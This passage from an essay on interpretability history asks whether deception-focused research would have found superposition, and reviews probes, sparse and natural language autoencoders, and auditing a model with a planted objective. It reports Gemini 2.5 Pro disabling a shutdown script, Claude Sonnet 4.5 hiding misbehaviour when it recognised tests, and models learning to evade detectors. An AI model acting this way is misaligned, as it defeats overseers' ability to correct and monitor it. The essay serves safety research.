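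| Covariate shift | Eight datasets with altered test examples, such as another language | Often worse than logistic regression |

The probes had trouble with altered examples partly because they relied on irrelevant features. In one dataset, the task was to detect whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room", and the eight features with the largest differences included one for objects and materials in scientific experiments. Keeping only the feature that a language model judged most relevant raised the AUROC on altered examples by 0.024. On a dataset about logical entailment, the same approach raised it by 0.052.

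Kantamneni and colleagues mention two earlier negative results for sparse autoencoders, one on separating geographical information and one on removing knowledge about bioweapons. They also list a few successes, including one in which sparse autoencoder features helped remove bias from a classifier. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results in 2025 and gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

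These comparisons are strong evidence that someone with labels should usually start with an ordinary probe, but they are weaker evidence about unnamed goals. A sparse autoencoder computes its features from the activations, so it can't add information about the input, and it may lose some. Its possible advantage is a good guess about which directions are meaningful. A probe can find a suitable direction without this guess if it is trained on labels. But nobody can fit a probe without labels, so a researcher searching for an unnamed goal may have only the guess to go on.

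A method for finding unnamed goals should be compared with other methods that don't need labels, such as prompting the model, searching its training data or looking at principal components. Principal components are a poor choice for a rare goal because they favor directions with high variance. A feature with strength 1 that is present in one input out of 100,000 adds only about 0.00001 to the variance along its direction, compared with 0.09 for a feature present in one out of ten.

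The labelled results still matter, because an autoencoder that represents known concepts badly will probably represent unknown ones badly too. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried something closer to discovery, using feature descriptions to find misleading patterns and quality problems in datasets. The results initially looked promising, but simple methods without sparse autoencoders gave similar ones.

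### Putting activations into words

Some methods translate activations into text without using a list of features. The simplest, the logit lens, applies the model's final step to a middle layer's activations to see which tokens they make most likely. Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about activation vectors. In the AuditBench tests, they were among the best tools that use activations, and they did better than ordinary chat on eight of the 14 behaviours.

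The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't need a question. They use two extra copies of the model. One receives an activation vector h and writes a description z of a few hundred tokens. The other tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. With R(z) as the rebuilt vector, training reduces

$$|h - R(z)|^2 .$$

This formula doesn't require the text to be readable, so the researchers started the two copies off with readable text by training them on summaries written by another model. By the end of training, the rebuilt vectors accounted for 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

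Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, on the planted objective, agents with this tool succeeded between 12% and 15% of the time without any training data. Agents without the tool succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the descriptions of its activations and found the behaviour described as a known bias of reward models.

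The comparison with sparse autoencoders was not entirely even. Both tools had learned from generic text, but the describing model started as a copy of the target, so it had indirect access to what the target had learned from the invented documents. The choice of layer also mattered, because descriptions from a later layer mentioned specific biases but not the reward model. Earlier research on individual features had helped show where to look, since it had found a feature for reward-model bias in the layer the researchers used, just before the middle of the model.

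A description can also be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions often contained made-up details, such as quotations that were not in the input, although their general themes were more reliable. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that a describing model may need to learn from the same kind of data as its target, which suggests that it may use its own knowledge instead of reading the activations. The describing model might also reconstruct the text the target was processing.

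*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) offers evidence against that last possibility. Across 12 models separately trained to hint at a secret word without saying it, the descriptions stated the word at 14–27% of positions. When models with different secret words processed the same text, the descriptions differed accordingly, so they can't have come from the text alone.

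Researchers can use these methods without a theory of superposition. The describing model receives the whole activation vector, so researchers don't have to assume that features are directions or decide how many there are. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that this model might even read information stored non-linearly, which sparse autoencoders and linear probes could miss. If the layer is in superposition, the describing model has to learn to separate overlapping features, but researchers don't need to know that it does.

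Researchers may need to know about superposition if they want to be sure that a description of a model's activations leaves nothing out. Suppose 100 nearly orthogonal features of equal strength are active, each accounting for about 1% of the vector's squared length. A description could omit 20 of them and still let a second model rebuild 80% of the vector. A good reconstruction score therefore can't rule out a hidden goal. The model may also be unable to put some information into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a secret trigger that other methods can detect in the activations but the model can't describe.

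They also checked their descriptions against sparse autoencoder features and generally found strong agreement. In one case, a model ignored the result of a calculation tool and reported its own answer. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance, and a separate analysis of how its features influenced one another supported this. Researchers who never developed dictionary learning could still have invented natural language autoencoders, but would have had to check them in other ways.

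### Dictionary learning without believing in superposition

Someone could use dictionary learning successfully without believing in superposition. The algorithm needs only a collection of vectors and a choice of how many directions to learn. A researcher could treat it as a way of sorting activations into themes, much as one might sort them into 10,000 clusters in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Nobody would take the number of clusters as evidence about how many features the network stores. In the example about AI regulation, the features led to the questions, and the model's answers confirmed the suspicion. That procedure would have worked whatever made the features readable.

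The size of the dictionary would not necessarily lead a user to discover superposition either. Kantamneni and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders with about 16,000 to a million directions, all far more than the model has dimensions, and found that the number made relatively little difference to the probes. A user who saw this might simply choose a convenient size.

Searching for an unnamed goal gives a researcher more reason to think about how many directions a model has. If the first few thousand directions include nothing suspicious, the goal might be among those not yet found, so it makes sense to look for more. If meaningful, stable directions keep appearing after they outnumber the dimensions, as Arora and colleagues found with word embeddings, superposition is a natural explanation. Deception research could have reached the idea this way without anyone studying a vision network. But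 in the tests so far, prompting models and searching their training data found planted behaviours more reliably than sparse autoencoders did, so researchers who chose tools only by their results might have given up on dictionary learning before they found more directions than dimensions.

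## What a research programme aimed only at deception would have looked at

Anyone who reads a language model's neurons one at a time will soon find polysemantic ones, but someone who only fits probes may never see any. Whether deception researchers would have noticed them therefore depends partly on what they chose to examine between about 2019 and 2023. They could have read neurons, looked for directions in activation space or studied only model behaviour. Safety researchers have tried all three, so there is some evidence about what each approach is likely to reveal.

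### A shortage of deceptive models

In 2019 there was little deception to study. Language models often wrote false statements, but nobody had good evidence that they were trying to mislead anyone. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, says in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that more capable models have made it possible to study new questions experimentally. One example is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. He says people had theorised about it for years but observed only minor signs of it before 2025.

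A deception-only rule would therefore have left interpretability researchers with few projects of any kind between 2018 and 2020, when Olah and colleagues were studying the image classifier InceptionV1. Some would probably have turned to theory or other safety work. Others might have chosen a stand-in for deception, such as whether a model represents a simple statement as true or false. They could have started studying that in 2019, since they already had language models and linear probes, but the best-known studies of it came out in late 2022 and 2023.

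### Reading neurons

In May 2023 a safety team at OpenAI chose to interpret neurons on a very large scale. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* justifies the project on the grounds that it might be hard to tell from a model's outputs whether it engages in deception or relies on biased shortcuts. The project was also part of a plan to automate alignment research, so deception was only one of its motives.

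In this method, GPT-4 read passages of text marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. It then used only the explanation to predict the neuron's activations on further text. The explanation's score measured how well the predictions matched the real activations.

The team applied this to all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. Over 1,000 of them, or about one in 300, had explanations that scored at least 0.8, which OpenAI took to mean the explanation covered most of what made the neuron highly active. The vast majority of explanations scored poorly.

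Polysemanticity was an obvious possible cause of the low scores, and OpenAI listed it among the method's limitations. But a neuron might also represent a single concept that people have no word for. GPT-4 also wrote worse explanations than humans did, which may have caused some of the low scores. Scores rose when the team used a more capable model to write the explanations, or had GPT-4 look for counterexamples and revise its explanations. A team without the idea of superposition would have had plenty of sensible things to try before questioning whether neurons were the right unit to study.

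Automation also makes mixed neurons harder to notice. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) notes that automatic methods typically give each feature a single description. If a neuron responds to citations, Korean text and web requests, the result is one vague sentence with a low score. A person who reads the passages that activate the neuron will see the mixture at once. If only one neuron in five were visibly mixed, someone looking at 20 random neurons would have about a 99% chance of seeing at least one. Deception researchers who read GPT-2's neurons by hand in 2019 would probably have noticed them on the first day. They could also have read about them, since *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* calls it well known that neurons are often polysemantic and cites work from as early as 2016.

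It is less clear what they would have done next. We can't learn much about this from the OpenAI project, because its members already knew the theory. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind the announcement, has two authors who had worked on *Zoom In*, and it thanks Olah for discussions. Leo Gao, another member of the team, ran experiments on finding directions to explain instead of neurons. A year later, OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) reported 16 million features in GPT-4's activations and no longer used single neurons as the unit of analysis. So people who began with neurons moved to directions quickly, but they had a published theory that gave them a reason to.

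A team studying only deception would also have had no reason to explain all 307,200 neurons. OpenAI wrote that there was "a long way to go" before its techniques could reveal dishonesty. The team would have compared activations on honest and dishonest text, picked the few dozen neurons that differed most, and found that many of them also respond to unrelated things. It would have concluded that single neurons make poor lie detectors and that a weighted sum of many neurons, known as a linear probe, works better. Only researchers who wanted to explain the neurons would still have needed to work out why they respond to unrelated things.

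### Looking for directions

The closest thing to a deception-only programme in these years was research on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it knows even when its ordinary outputs don't reveal it. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, set out the problem in December 2021 with a thought experiment about an AI that guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. If a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the predicted video still shows the diamond, although the AI's internal state may contain the information that it is gone.

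Researchers could train a "reporter" to answer questions, such as whether the diamond is still there, from the AI's internal state. But they can only label the cases they understand themselves. In those cases, a reporter that predicts what a person would conclude from the video fits the labels just as well as one that reports the information in the AI's internal state. This problem would remain in a network with a separate neuron for every feature, because it comes from the labels.

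In December 2022 Burns and others tried to do without labels. They turned each yes-or-no question into two statements, one with each answer, and recorded the model's activations for both. They then looked for a direction from which to calculate the probabilities $p_+$ and $p_-$ that the two statements are true, choosing it to minimise

$$(p_+ + p_- - 1)^2 + \min(p_+, p_-)^2 .$$

The first term is small when exactly one of the two statements counts as true. The second penalises the useless solution of giving both a probability of 0.5. In 2023 Farquhar and others at Google DeepMind showed that many properties other than truth can satisfy these conditions, so the method may find the wrong one. That is a serious problem, but solving it requires a better way to specify truth, and knowing how many features share the layer doesn't provide one.

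None of this work required looking at individual neurons, so researchers who pursued it would have found polysemantic neurons late and by accident, if at all.

Researchers studying only deception might have come closer to superposition by using directions in a model's activations to change its behaviour. Anthropic found no misaligned behaviour when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, because the model had recognised the tests. Nanda describes the remedy in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from December 2025. The researchers took the difference in activations between a prompt about being in a test and one about talking to a real user, and subtracted it from the model's activations. The model then misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases.

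That 8% may show how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. Or the vector may also have contained concepts related to misbehaviour, and subtracting it caused the misbehaviour. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* calls the second explanation unlikely here but important to check. Overlapping feature directions could cause such a side effect, but a careful researcher could test for it by subtracting other vectors of the same length, without a theory of why directions overlap.

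### Studying behaviour alone

A deception programme could also have chosen not to study the model's internals, and then it would never have found a polysemantic neuron. Some people concerned with safety would have preferred this. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, an online essay, rejects auditing for deception as a reason to do interpretability and argues that conceptual advances are more pressing.

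Even specialists in model internals sometimes find that studying behaviour is enough. Nanda's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down. While solving maths problems on a computer that was due to shut down before it had finished, the model sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, Gemini always complied, and they stopped there. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* acknowledges that the organisation Palisade later found some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with this instruction.

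This option was weaker in 2019, when models did not write out long chains of reasoning that researchers could read. A team that wanted to know what GPT-2 "believed" would have had more reason to look inside the model than a team studying Gemini in 2025. But it would probably have used a probe, because the method was familiar and needed little compute.

### Proxy tasks and curiosity

In December 2025 interpretability researchers argued publicly about whether to choose projects by expected usefulness at all. Nanda's team had previously aimed to reverse engineer networks almost completely, but he was disappointed with the progress his team and others had made. He now recommends starting from a "North Star", an intermediate goal that would help advanced AI go well, and measuring progress on a proxy task that can be done on present models, such as finding the hidden goal of a specially trained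 model. He recommends trying simple methods first, such as prompting and probing, and developing complicated ones only when those fail.

A large part of the case is the experience of Nanda's team with sparse autoencoders, which it worked on for most of 2024. Nanda says he learned little in the first half of that year, when the team was mainly improving how well the autoencoders reconstructed activations. The team learned more once it tried them on concrete tasks. They were useful for finding unexpected hypotheses but, as others also found, did worse than simple methods such as probes when the concept was already known.

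This strategy lets researchers follow their curiosity without a proxy task if they start in a setting that is likely to be useful, limit their time and eventually test what they find. The team often aims for two weeks, though researchers can continue if they still have ideas or see progress. The test can be as simple as predicting what a particular intervention will do. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* answers the objection that the most important insights come from undirected work with "We think this might be true!" and says that some of the field should work that way. It argues only that too many researchers already do, because they enjoy it.

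The best-known objection came in a comment under the post. Its writer, whom other commenters call Richard, is probably the AI researcher Richard Ngo, since he mentions his own theory of "coalitional agency". He argued that reasoning about impact steers people away from important science. In a version he called provocative, he said that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will change the world. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to do so before inventing their theories, and considering only plans that would work within ten years.

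Commenters questioned how far this generalises. One replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work, so people who think such work can make AI safe enough should generally prefer it. Another pointed out that curiosity had also driven progress in AI, and with it the dangers that safety researchers now worry about. Richard answered that early AI researchers had been trying to understand cognition, but the field set this aside in favour of results that were easier to measure. He added that most of his complaint concerned other areas of AI safety, and that mechanistic interpretability was one of only two areas that seemed robustly good to him.

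Bau's *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) replied to Nanda with the history of the telescope. Spectacle-makers invented it and merchants found uses for it, but Galileo pointed it at the sky, where there was no practical reason to look. A reader objected that Galileo was already deeply interested in the great scientific questions of his time, and Bau agreed and revised the text. Bau counts lie detection as one of his own lab's three aims, but not the most important.

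Leo Gao, who had worked on OpenAI's neuron project, takes a middle position in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He calls open-ended exploration "disproportionately effective at producing breakthroughs" but agrees that researchers need ways to measure progress. He compares full understanding to a debugger, which can reveal assumptions programmers didn't know they were making. A critic replied that full understanding is probably impossible because no one could hold all the detail of a modern AI system in their head.

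### Superposition as a test case

Superposition would be an obvious example for this dispute, but Richard, Bau and Gao don't mention it. Nanda's post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, does, but for a different purpose. It says that if future AI turns out to be very different from language models, it would be reasonable to prioritise topics that have stayed relevant for years and across different kinds of network, such as superposition.

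The case for curiosity implies that a deception-only rule would have prevented or at least delayed the discovery of superposition, and the early history fits. The cat-and-car neuron turned up during work on visualisation, and in 2017 nobody could have explained how it would help to catch a lying language model. A deception programme would also have had an effective alternative in the linear probe, which takes little compute. In a 2026 blog post, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh argues that judging interpretability against simple methods favours work that beats those methods, whether or not it produces understanding. Research on superposition could have failed such a test, because it explained neurons but did not, at first, improve detection.

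Richard's claim describes the vision research of 2017 to 2020 much better than it describes the toy-model experiments of 2022. Before they had any practical results, Elhage and colleagues explained how their work might help to rule out deception. So they had a theory of how it would matter, whether or not that theory turns out to be right.

The research that uncovered superposition would have fared better under Nanda's rules than under a deception-only rule. Reading InceptionV1 took years, but the team could have shown progress at every check. For example, they could have predicted from the weights which images would activate a car detector, which is the sort of modest test he accepts. The link to safety would have been harder to show, although image classifiers were among the most capable networks in 2018. The toy models might have had more trouble, because the full post sets a higher standard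 for such artificial settings, including a convincing goal and proxy task. Elhage and colleagues had a goal, but their toy models had invented features and contained no deception to detect.

None of this shows which strategy produces more discoveries. We remember Newton, Darwin and Galileo because they succeeded, and superposition is an example chosen for the same reason. To compare the strategies, we would also have to count the curiosity-led projects that produced nothing and the useful results that researchers missed while working on them.

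### The cost of finding superposition later

Even if deception researchers had discovered superposition several years later, most of their successful results so far would probably not have been delayed. The table gives an estimate for each kind of work, assuming that language models developed as they did.

| Work on deception or hidden goals | Likely effect of a later discovery |
|---|---|
| Probes for sleeper agents, strategic deception and knowing falsehoods | None, because the method needs only contrasting examples |
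| Subtracting evaluation awareness from Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None on the method; side effects harder to interpret |
| Audits by prompting or searching training data | None |
| Audits with sparse autoencoders | Delay, unless researchers adopted dictionary learning for other reasons |
| Natural language autoencoders | Small delay, because earlier work on features helped with the choice of layer and the checks |
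| Proof that a model has no deceptive circuits | Longer delay to something nobody has achieved |

Sparse autoencoders might have arrived only a little later, because dictionary learning was decades old and researchers were already trying it on neural networks before 2022. A later start would have freed some people for other work, including Nanda's team during much of 2024. But researchers would have lost a tool for generating hypotheses about a model when they didn't know what to look for.

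The last row of the table shows the two sides' sharpest disagreement about the value of understanding superposition. Gurnee and colleagues consider it on the critical path to "ambitious full-model interpretability", which is more than a lie detector requires. Nanda thinks the hope of reverse engineering a model fully enough to be sure it contains no deception is too narrow a reason for doing interpretability. If he is right, a delay in understanding superposition would not have set deception research back much.

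Skipping the work on superposition would matter more if simple detectors stopped working. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* warns that using a detector to improve a model also rewards the model for hiding what the detector looks for. Researchers who understood the model's internals might find out how it was evading the detector and correct the cause. To do that, they would need to know what else the layer represents, and they would lack the years of work on superposition that could have helped them find out.
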